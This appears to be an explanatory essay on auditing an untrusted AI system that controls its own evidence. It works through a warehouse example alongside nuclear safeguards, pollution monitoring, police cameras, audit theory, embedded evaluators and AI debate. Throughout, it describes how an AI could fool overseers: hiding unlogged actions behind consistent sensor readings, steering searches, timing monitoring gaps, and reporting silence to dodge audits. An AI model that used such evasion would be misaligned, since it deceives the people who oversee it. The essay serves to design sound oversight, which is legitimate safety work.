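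The meter alone would be weak evidence. If the chargers' consumption varies randomly with a standard deviation of 4 kWh, an excess of 6 kWh or more will occur about one night in fifteen. An excess of 6 kWh on each of 30 nights would total 180 kWh, while the standard deviation of the total would be only about 22 kWh. Chance could hardly explain that, but cold weather that drained the batteries faster all month could.

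With 200 trips in the log, the manager might interpret different readings like this:

| Door counter | Charger meter | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 kWh | The log is right, or the errors cancel out |
| 424 | 106 kWh | The log leaves out 12 trips |
| 424 | 100 kWh | People on foot set off the counter |
| 400 | 106 kWh | Unlogged trips stayed inside the building, or the night was cold |
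| 376 | 100 kWh | The counter missed 24 passages |

Matching totals can hide errors that offset each other, so she should also compare the records by time. If the door opened at 02:14 and the log has no trip near that time, something is missing even if the night's total is right. Comparing times doesn't help if an unlogged forklift follows a logged one so closely that the counter registers them as one, but the meter would still show the extra electricity.

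A mismatch shows that trips are missing, but not what the forklifts did on them. Reconciliation also can't catch a forklift that speeds on a trip the log does list, because the door count and the electricity use would be about the same as at normal speed. The two records must also be separate, because if the AI system's software fills in the door counts from its own list of trips, they will always agree.

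### Seals and cameras at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses reconciliation to check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to forbidden purposes. States declare what material they hold, and inspectors make their own measurements to verify that the declarations are correct and complete. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes this accounting as the agency's basic method, supplemented by seals and surveillance.

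Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container or cabinet, and cameras and radiation detectors record what happens. In 2023, the IAEA carried out 3,136 field verifications, verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities. Refuelling a light-water reactor can take weeks, and the IAEA says that with recordings its inspectors don't have to be there throughout. They can compare the recordings with what the operator declared.

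As plants become more automated, the agency often has to share instruments with their operators. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the conditions. Shared equipment stays under seal, and the plant's staff can't open it unless the agency is present. The agency approves and installs every software update. It requires readings to be cryptographically protected before anyone at the plant could change them, and it assumes that the plant's staff can read any unencrypted data that leaves the sealed enclosure.

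The rules also cover less obvious leaks. If the plant's operator receives the data, it will notice when a sensor breaks down and might take advantage. If a motion detector switches on a camera, the operator might learn from the signal how much movement is possible without triggering the camera, so the agency has to disguise the signal. Tolk and Zendel assume an opponent who knows everything about the equipment except its passwords and secret keys, and who probably has a copy to practise on. The protection therefore doesn't depend on keeping the sensors' locations secret from the operator.

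The agency also withholds shared readings until the operator has made its declaration. Every instrument has some error, and an operator that saw the reading first could adjust its declaration to fit. Suppose the forklifts in the warehouse made 212 trips and the door counter missed 10 of the 424 passages. An AI system that already has the reading of 414 can log 207 trips, matching the counter exactly while hiding five trips. If it has to submit its log first, it can't use the reading to work out how many trips it can leave out.

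The agency can still use data from instruments it doesn't trust to check for consistency, and the manager could use the AI system's own cameras in the same way. But Tolk and Zendel point out that without adequate protection for its equipment and data, the agency could only answer "I don't know" if asked whether anyone had ever tried to tamper with them.

Nuclear accounting works partly because material that entered a plant must still be there, have left, or have turned into something else, so the records must balance. Near misses can't be checked this way. For software agents, computing time and electricity come closer, since another company often meters them for billing.

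Inspectors also depend on the state's consent. Iran announced on June 28, 2025 that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA, and according to Georgia Tech it removed surveillance cameras from its centrifuge halls. That November, the head of the IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had returned to many of the sites not affected by the June military attacks, but that restoring full inspections would take more engagement. The warehouse's owner can install a meter without the AI system's permission, but an outside regulator that wants sensors inside an AI company would be in a position more like the IAEA's.

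### Pollution monitors that miss bad days

American states run many of the monitors that determine whether they comply with federal air-quality limits, so the monitored party also operates the sensor. A monitor on a Jersey City firehouse took readings a third less often on pollution-alert days. It first attracted suspicion in September 2013, when it stopped for 13 days, its longest gap in about a decade. During that gap, officials deliberately caused five days of traffic jams near the George Washington Bridge. A federal investigation blamed a malfunction, and the monitor had stopped three days before the jams began.

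According to Mu and colleagues, states have a reason to skip monitoring on high-pollution days and the means to do it. A county that exceeds pollution limits faces expensive requirements to cut emissions. Rules typically allow a monitor to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter, and regulators ignore the missing days. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution.

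Mu and colleagues compared how often each monitor produced data in the week around an alert and further from it. They then moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. For Jersey City, 1.4% of the random trials did.

The test flagged 11.7% of 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, compared with about 5% expected by chance. That is about 159 monitors against an expected 68, so chance could account for roughly four in ten of those flagged. The excess came from monitors that recorded less during alerts. Monitors in counties that violated the limits were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

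EPA officials suggested that local agencies might innocently take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a period of high pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that a record with such gaps understates pollution whatever the motive.

Other sources can partly fill the gaps. Estimates from monitors within 20 miles explained 81.4% of the variation in recorded fine-particle pollution but covered only 38.6% of the missing readings. A model using satellite observations covered every day. In both sets of estimates, the flagged monitors' missing days included more very polluted days than their recorded days did, while the other monitors showed no such difference.

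An AI system could time gaps in monitoring better than a state can, because a state has to forecast pollution, while the system orders the risky jobs itself. Its gaps would also be harder to fill with data from nearby sensors. Polluted air drifts past the next monitor too, but a camera in aisle 3 doesn't record a near miss in aisle 4.

In Mu and colleagues' theoretical model, an operator reports everything only if the penalty for leaving out a day is at least the fine for one more bad day plus the cost of taking the reading. Counting each missing recording as a violation might therefore be slightly too lenient if recording takes the system any effort or resources.

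Sensors run by an outside operator can still be unreliable if the operator wants business from the party it monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a Chinese reform that transferred control of pollution stations from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. According to slides for the paper, the firms then became 16.6 percentage points more likely to win contracts from the local governments they monitored, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements showed no change. If an AI system chooses a site's contractors, the firm that maintains the site's independent cameras has a similar incentive to favor the system.

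### Police officers who choose when to record

A body camera moves with the officer it monitors, and the officer can often switch it off. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) analysed ten trials involving 2,122 officers. The researchers randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public from the moment they left their vehicle, and to tell people they were being recorded.

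Across all ten trials, cameras had no effect on how often officers used force. The results looked very different once the researchers grouped the trials by how far officers had followed the rules:

| Trials | Who decided when to record | Force on camera shifts, compared with shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The rules, on all shifts | 37% lower |
| 3 | Officers, on camera shifts only | 71% higher |
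| 4 | Officers, on all shifts | No difference |

The trials weren't randomly assigned to groups, so the police forces that let officers choose may have differed in other ways. Ariel and colleagues don't know why force increased in the middle group. They speculate that officers switched on their cameras when an encounter was already turning aggressive, and that this made the other person more aggressive. The figures count the force that officers reported using, whether or not a camera was running. Filming only the violent encounters therefore couldn't by itself raise the figures, but officers might have been more careful to report incidents they had filmed.

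The researchers recommend leaving cameras on for the whole shift, and recording continuously seems sensible for an AI system too. But their study doesn't measure how misleading the chosen footage was, because they didn't compare it with what happened off camera. Any deterrent effect depends on how officers and suspects react to being filmed, and an AI system might react differently or not at all.

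Their method of checking compliance is easier to apply elsewhere. Where they could, they compared the roster with data that the cameras collected automatically. They counted a shift as a breach if it was scheduled to run without cameras but had at least a minute of footage, or if it was scheduled to run with cameras but had no footage. A warehouse manager could compare the list of scheduled jobs with the cameras' running times in the same way.

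### When one story satisfies every sensor

Adding independent sensors gives an AI system fewer ways to hide what it did, but some may remain. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It operates so many devices in such complicated sequences that people can't follow its plans, so they judge each plan by what the camera is likely to show afterwards. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and all of them can produce the same picture. An AI system that didn't control the camera couldn't tamper with the footage, but it could still replace the diamond with a fake, and the camera would accurately record the fake.

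Christiano and colleagues agree that many independent sensors are good to have, perhaps with cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on them. They think the sensors might fail against a sophisticated enough system, and they consider it dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI system guarding it.

A sensor can rule out only events that would have changed its reading. Suppose the warehouse system sends 12 unlogged forklifts so close behind logged ones that the door counter misses them, and offsets the 6 kWh they use by leaving other batteries less than full. The counter reads 400 and the meter 100 kWh, the same as on a night with no unlogged forklifts. A third sensor, such as a scale in the floor, would help only if its reading differed between the two nights.

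A system that searches for plans may find rare ones that evade every sensor. Suppose there are a million possible ways to hide a violation, and each new sensor exposes 90% of those that remain. After five sensors, ten are left. A system that chose its plans without considering the sensors would be very unlikely to pick one of the ten, but a system that looks for plans with good readings on all five sensors might find one.

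In principle, the same argument applies to sending a person to look. Christiano and colleagues treat a visitor who writes a report as another sensor, and in their worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

Alignment Research Center's follow-up post *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a second set of sensors that the system never has to predict and that people would consult only when judging what happened. The system might still notice these sensors, or guess where they are from the overseers' past behaviour. It wouldn't have to guess exactly right, because it could plan for any sensor that might be there. No sensor would be enough to detect some kinds of deception. The post's extreme example is an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in the room with fakes and imitates the result of almost any test.

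The Alignment Research Center claims that such failures are possible, not that they are likely. For today's warehouse system, fooling a door counter, a meter and an unannounced visitor at the same time would be far harder than avoiding one camera. The argument isn't a reason to avoid installing sensors, but it means that agreement among them is never proof.

Christiano and colleagues would rather train the system to report what it knows, such as whether the video shows what is in the room. But people can check its answers only in cases they understand. A system that learned to give the answer a person would believe after watching the video would do as well as an honest one in those cases, but would mislead people in cases they don't understand.

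### Privacy, upkeep and more data to read

Independent sensors are harder to maintain. If a sealed instrument breaks, the plant's staff can't repair it until someone from the agency arrives. Tolk and Zendel add that building security features into an instrument after its design is complete has proved expensive and may be impossible.

Extra cameras also record people who have done nothing wrong. The police trials let officers switch off their cameras in some situations, such as serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants. A warehouse might keep cameras out of changing rooms and the canteen. These exemptions are reasonable, but each creates a blind spot that the AI system can identify. Sensors that record less information can help. For example, a door counter in the canteen corridor could detect a forklift going in without recording who was eating there.

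Adding imperfect sensors gives overseers more data to check, including false alarms. If a door counter gets 1% of its 400 nightly passages wrong, the manager has about four mismatches to explain each night, or 120 a month. Five such doors would produce 600 a month, and she has time to watch only 100 recordings. If she asks the AI system to pick out the mismatches that matter, it is choosing her evidence again. She can instead draw 100 mismatches at random or pay for more accurate counters.

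## Audits in which the overseer chooses what to inspect

A random draw gives every recording the same chance of review, which is wasteful when the safety manager already has a good idea where to look. If a worker tells her that forklifts cut through the pedestrian area after midnight, she should watch the midnight footage. A *targeted audit* is an inspection of items that the overseer picks for a reason, such as a tip or a suspicion. The AI system that runs the warehouse may still influence which recordings she picks.

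### Free choices from a prepared menu

Suppose the manager may open any of the 10,000 recordings. The system suggests that she check whether forklifts keep to the speed limit. She uses a sound method to pick 100 trips and finds no speeding. If the real problem is that the system stores pallets in front of the fire exits, she has missed it even though she picked every trip herself, because she checked only what the system suggested.

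The system can also steer an overseer through its search tool. Suppose she chooses to search for night shifts, and the archive holds 1,500 night recordings, 60 of which show violations. The system's search page displays 200 of the 1,500 as "most relevant", all of them clean, so any 20 she picks from the page will be clean. If she had drawn 20 at random from all 1,500, she would have had a 56% chance of seeing at least one violation.

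When a search depends on the system's own labels, a proof that it returned every match doesn't help, but the overseer can test the search tool against a random sample. Suppose she draws 100 recordings from the sealed list, watches them and finds five near misses. If she then searches the archive for near misses and the results include only two of those five, the tool is probably missing many others too, although five recordings give only a rough idea of how many. The system must not know which recordings she drew, or it could make sure that her search returns the near misses among them. The Hugging Face investigators used random messages from the agents' board to test OpenAI's set of transcripts in much the same way.

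The choice of auditor also matters, because a manager has a reason to avoid awkward questions if the site can replace her for asking them.

### Checking one fact after hearing a claim

An overseer can also let the system make its case before deciding what to check. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out the best way to do this when the overseer can check only one fact. In one of their examples, a worker tells an employer how well he did in two previous jobs. She wants to hire him only if his average performance was good enough, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers. He wants the job whatever the truth is, and she can't punish him for lying, so she has to assume that he will say whatever is most likely to get him hired.

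Suppose the worker's score in each job is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and he deserves the new job if the two scores add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what he says, the best she can do is interview his first former employer and hire the worker if his score there is at least 1/2. She then makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She does better by asking him to name a job in which he scored at least 2/3, and hiring him if that employer confirms it. This rule wrongly rejects a worker who scored 0.6 in both jobs and wrongly accepts one who scored 0.7 and 0.1, but it is wrong only one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better in this case.

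The worker chooses the evidence here, much as a curator does, but the employer still gains from listening to him because she sets the score he must show and many unsuitable workers have no score as high as 2/3. A warehouse with 500 violations among 10,000 recordings, however, can always produce another clean recording.

The choice of what to check is random because a claimant can exploit a fixed rule. Suppose a worker's two previous jobs each went either well or badly, and the employer wants only workers who did well in both. If she always calls the same former employer, everyone who did well in that job gets hired, even if they did badly in the other. If she hears the claim and then tosses a coin to decide whom to call, a worker who did well in only one job gets hired half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that if she never turns away a worker who did well in both jobs, her chance of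 hiring someone who did well only in the first and her chance of hiring someone who did well only in the second must add up to at least 1. With two jobs, the coin spreads the mistakes more evenly but doesn't reduce them.

With three facts, choosing at random which one to inspect can reduce the overseer's mistakes. Suppose each of three loading bays was equally likely to be safe or unsafe last month, independently of the others. The manager wants to approve the site if at least two were safe, but she has time to inspect only one. She asks the system to name two safe bays, tosses a coin to decide which of them to inspect, and approves the site if that bay was safe. A site with two or three safe bays always passes. If only one bay was safe, the system also has to name an unsafe one, so the site passes half the time. Exactly one bay is safe in three of the eight possible combinations, so her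 chance of a mistake is $\tfrac{3}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 19%.

The best rule that doesn't use randomness is wrong 25% of the time. For instance, the overseer could approve any site that can show that bay 1 or bay 2 was safe, but she would then wrongly approve every site where only bay 1 or only bay 2 was safe.

Random checks can help most when one fact means little without the other. In another of the paper's examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to examine only one of them. If each testimony could take any of five forms, all equally likely, the judge can ask the lawyer to state both testimonies and then check one at random. The judge will be wrong 10% of the time, compared with 16% under the best fixed rule. But random checking doesn't help if each testimony could take more than two forms and the lawyer has to show that the two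 agree.

The system must name the bays before it learns which of them the manager will inspect. Otherwise, at a site with only one safe bay, it could list that bay in the position to be inspected and always pass. The theory also assumes that one check settles a fact for certain, but a month of footage from one bay may be too much to watch.

### Rewarding silence

Many overseers start from what a system reports about itself. The warehouse system lists its incidents and rates their severity, and the manager investigates those with the highest ratings. This uses her time efficiently if the reports are accurate, but it gives the system a reason to leave incidents out or rate them as minor.

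*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive for a language model that explains its own answers. The model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each factor in the question influenced the answer. In one example, the question is which of two job candidates a manager will probably hire, and the factors include the candidates' race, lateness and experience. A verifier can check a factor by replacing it several times, for example by changing a candidate's race, and counting how often the answer changes, but it has the budget to check only some factors.

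Suppose the true influence of factor $j$ is $\Delta_j$, the model reports $p_j$, and the verifier tests the factor with $n$ replacements. The model loses the square of the gap between its report and the measured influence. On average, a check takes away

$$(p_j-\Delta_j)^2+\frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term is zero for a truthful report. The second comes from measuring influence with only a few replacements, and even a truthful model can't avoid it. If the verifier chooses factors without looking at the report, the second term doesn't depend on the report, and the model does best by reporting truthfully. If the verifier instead checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid both terms for a factor by reporting that it had no influence.

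As an example, take a question with two factors, each of which changes the answer half the time. The verifier can afford to check one of them, with three replacements:

| How the verifier picks the factor | Average loss, truthful report | Average loss, both reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to claimed importance | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 10% of the budget at random, the rest by claimed importance | 0.083 | 0.033 |
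| 30% of the budget at random, the rest by claimed importance | 0.083 | 0.100 |

Silence benefits the system under the proportional rule partly because Zhang and colleagues assume that a report of all zeros triggers no checks. Reserving part of the budget for random checks, which they call a floor, means that a silent system can still be checked. In the example, the floor has to exceed 25% before honesty is a better strategy than complete silence. A smaller floor is enough when most factors either always or never change the answer, since the measurement error for those factors is zero.

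Zhang and colleagues tested these predictions with an artificial agent that calculated its best report in 4,000 cases, using influences measured on five commercial language models and four sets of questions. Under proportional checking, the agent reported 63.1% of factors truthfully and the other 36.9% as zero. It reported every factor truthfully when the checks didn't depend on the report, and about 98% truthfully with a 10% floor. A bonus for reporting more factors led the agent to report an importance of about 0.39 for factors that had no influence.

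When the researchers showed the five language models the expected payoff of each possible report, the models overwhelmingly chose silence under proportional checking and the truth under checks that ignored the report. When the models saw only a description of the audit rule, they chose the truth much less often, so they were responding to the payoffs they were shown more than working out the incentive themselves. This is somewhat reassuring for overseers today, but training on the results of such audits could favour silence even in a model that never works out why silence is rewarded.

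An overseer can safely use the system's report to choose what to audit if the audits concentrate on the claims that benefit the system. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays benefits according to what people claim and can audit only some of the claims. The agency sets a chance of audit for each possible claim and penalises the false claims it finds. One example is an American programme that makes monthly payments to people with less than $2,000 in countable assets.

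Suppose the warehouse system earns 10 points for reporting a clean shift and 4 for admitting an incident, and loses 20 points if an audit exposes a false report. If the manager audits a share $p$ of the shifts reported as clean, lying about an incident earns the system $10-20p$ points on average, so admitting it is better when $p$ is above 30%. At exactly 30% the two options earn the same, and Das and colleagues assume that agents then do whatever is worst for the auditor, so the manager should audit slightly more than 30%. Auditing admitted incidents does not deter lying any further, although she may want to review them to learn what went wrong. If she audits only admitted incidents, the system always earns more by lying.

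Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the agency would do no better by waiting for all the claims and then adjusting its audit rates to the overall mix. One assumption is that each claimant is too small to change the mix, which holds for thousands of benefit claims but not for a warehouse in which one system writes every report.

### Dividing a hundred reviews

A manager who suspects certain recordings can review those, sample the whole archive at random, or do some of each. Suppose she suspects the 500 recordings from the cold store. The archive contains 50 violations, and she thinks they are equally likely to be all in the cold store or all elsewhere. She has time to review 100 recordings. The last column gives her chances of finding a violation if the curator predicts that she will target the cold store and keeps every violation out of it.

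| Targeted reviews | Random reviews of the whole archive | Chance of finding a violation | Chance if the curator foresees the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 90 | 57% | 36% |
| 30 | 70 | 63% | 30% |
| 50 | 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

These figures use the standard detection formula for any random sample. With an even split, she is almost certain to find a violation if the violations are in the cold store. If they are elsewhere, she can find one only through her 50 random reviews, and the chance is 22%. The average of the two chances is about 61%.

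The overseer does slightly better with 30 targeted reviews than with 50, whether or not the curator foresees the target. If the violations are in the cold store, 10% of the recordings there show one, so 30 reviews give her a 96% chance of finding at least one, and the next 20 would be more useful elsewhere. Even if she is 90% sure that the violations are in the cold store, she has a 92% chance of finding one if she splits her reviews evenly, compared with 90% if she uses them all on the cold store.

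The curator may foresee the overseer's target because she asked for cold-store footage last month, or typed "cold store" into a search page that the system runs. She can keep her searches on her own computer and choose her targets after the archive has committed to the month's record, but the curator can still guess them in advance from her habits.

Overseers naturally look for the types of violation they have found before, which makes their targets easy to predict. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign a violation after the regulator detects it, so that the regulator has to detect the new version too. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring may increase the regulator's workload without reducing the total harm. A manager who keeps targeting last month's type of violation risks the same result, and would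 have to rely on her random inspections to find the new type.

Inspecting a target can be useful even if the curator foresees it. If the suspected class covers the aisles where people work, and the curator therefore moves its risky jobs to empty aisles, the site becomes safer even though the manager finds nothing. But she can't treat the clean footage as evidence about the rest of the warehouse.

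### Who appoints and pays the auditor

An auditor who is free to inspect anything may still have a reason not to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this system in 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, switched to new rules. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

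Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pollution varies among plants.

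The new rules changed how auditors were appointed, paid and supervised all at once, so the experiment can't show the effect of random assignment alone. It does show that an audit can fail when the auditor's next contract depends on the result, even if the auditor can take measurements directly at the plant. A warehouse has the same problem if its AI system hires the reviewers or picks the software that reviews the footage.

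### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such *embedded evaluators* could in principle look for evidence themselves, whereas outside reviewers mostly depend on what a company sends them. Here a company, rather than an AI system, has an interest in the result, but the same choices arise over who sets the question, who finds the evidence and who picks the auditor.

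Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for how they should do so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable when a report might help attackers. There is more reason for caution when the company under assessment lists the topics, even if independent assessors would have chosen the same ones.

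On October 22, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11, before these promises. According to The Straits Times, each organisation sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some of its technical staff. Access to the code matters because it lets a researcher inspect parts of the system that nobody thought to point out. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

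The researchers looked directly for vulnerabilities and found several. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The researchers examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it during the pilot. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, so readers have only the company's word for them.

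OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, sets out the company's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Several of the terms show how an overseer can be free to choose which items to inspect while someone else chooses the question. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run and the access both sides agree on, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches. Choosing the largest run is better than letting OpenAI pick a run it likes, but readers learn nothing about the other runs. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged that this scope was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

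Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will see "select" internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part. Duflo and colleagues' experiment suggests that refusing payment removes one pressure on an auditor, but that another remains if the audited company has a say in who is appointed.

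Conversations with employees are another source of evidence that OpenAI partly controls. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), these assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them, unless the company has approved that employee in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

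Von Arx's objection matters because employees can tell evaluators about problems they wouldn't have thought to search for in code and transcripts. If OpenAI picks the employees, the evaluators are less likely to hear from someone with an unwelcome tip, and so have less to guide a targeted audit.

The November agreements let evaluators say more about missing evidence than METR and Redwood could after the summer pilot. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI granted and refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

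These rights help because readers can be properly sceptical of an omission only if they know about it. A refused request shows that Transluce wanted particular evidence and OpenAI withheld it, which is more informative than an undisclosed gap in the report. The refusal doesn't prove that the evidence was unfavourable, since OpenAI may have had security reasons to refuse.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its staff will have access to at least one of them. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will therefore see results only for released models, even though an unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

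## A second AI system that selects evidence against the first

A safety manager can watch only a hundred recordings a month, however well she chooses them. She could also give a second AI system access to the whole archive and reward it for finding what the first system left out.

Call the second system the *rival*. The curator has sent her a hundred clean recordings, as it could whether the archive holds 500 violations or none. If the rival then shows her one genuine recording of a forklift in a pedestrian area, she knows within minutes that the site isn't clean. If the rival shows her nothing, her conclusion depends on $f$, the chance that it would have shown her a violation if there had been 500. Starting from even odds, the probability of the bad case becomes

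$$\frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

This is 1% if $f$ is 99%, 9% if $f$ is 90%, and 33% if $f$ is 50%. The curator's recordings alone would have left it at 50%.

The arrangement rests on four premises:

- The rival can read everything the curator can. If the curator decides which files the rival may open, it still controls what the manager finds out.
- The two systems have opposed aims, so the rival gains by exposing what the curator hides.
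- Each side has room to reply. A clip of a forklift in the walkway might come from a safety drill, and the curator needs a chance to point to the drill schedule.
- The manager can tell which item matters once both sides have shown her theirs.

AI researchers call this kind of contest *debate*. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using an AI system is often in the consultancy setting, deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

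### Six pixels of a hidden digit

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tested the idea with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

In the debate, two programs saw the whole picture. One had to defend the true digit and the other a false one. Each named its digit, and they then took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. They couldn't misreport a pixel's value, but they could choose misleading pixels. The honest program won for 88.9% of pictures with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four, even though the researchers counted a picture as lost if the other program won with any of the nine false digits. Pixels chosen by two opposing programs were therefore more informative to the judge than a random sample of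 the same size.

The result depended on making the lying program name its digit in advance. When it could change its answer as the pixels appeared, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A manager should likewise get the curator to commit to a specific claim, such as "no forklift entered the pedestrian area in March", before the rival replies, because the curator could later reinterpret a vague claim like "the site is safe".

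Many of the successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest one couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. A rival AI system in the warehouse has the same difficulty showing that something didn't happen. It can show a forklift in the walkway, but no single recording shows that nobody inspected the brakes all month. The manager needs a record she knows to be complete to establish that.

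A rival that picks 50 recordings can also show 50 violations whether the site has 50 or 500, so the manager learns little from its selection about how common violations are. In theory, two opponents can settle the count with very little viewing. Suppose the curator claims that the archive holds 20 violations and the rival disputes it. The manager asks the curator to divide its count, and it claims 12 in the first 5,000 recordings and 8 in the rest. If the total is false, at least one of these numbers is also false, and the rival points to a false one. The curator then divides the count for that half, and the process repeats. After at most 14 divisions, the two disagree about a single recording, and the manager watches it.

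Irving and colleagues describe using this method to count prime numbers, as an example of a general theorem. Under the theorem, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. PSPACE includes problems that would take an astronomically long time to work through directly. In the warehouse example, perfect play means that the rival has correctly counted the violations in every part of the archive.

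### Quotations from a hidden story

Stories are closer than pixels to what an overseer reads. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between two answers to hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Advisers, mostly university debaters, had the full story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, two advisers defended opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, and had as much space per round as the two debaters combined.

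Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test with language models as advisers. They limited each exchange to 900 words, and both people and AI models acted as judges. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly:

| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
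| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

With human advisers, judges did better in debates than in consultancies, where they had a single adviser, although they saw less evidence. On average, quotations covered 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. A rival solves this problem if it knows the story well enough. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence despite having full access to the story.

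GPT-4 was a poor rival in 2023, but it was also bad at misleading judges. It quoted less than human advisers and repeated itself, and judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%). An opponent adds little when the first adviser is bad at misleading judges. Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. If that pattern holds, a rival becomes more useful as curators get better at presenting their case. The models had all been trained in ways that favour honesty, though, and Khan and colleagues caution that deceptive models might behave differently.

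Recchia and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the comparison with a single adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant might be right far more often. But the comparison seems fair for an untrusted curator. A curator that avoids showing violations argues that the site is clean whether or not it is, and the manager began by considering the two cases equally likely, so the manager should expect the curator to be wrong half the time.

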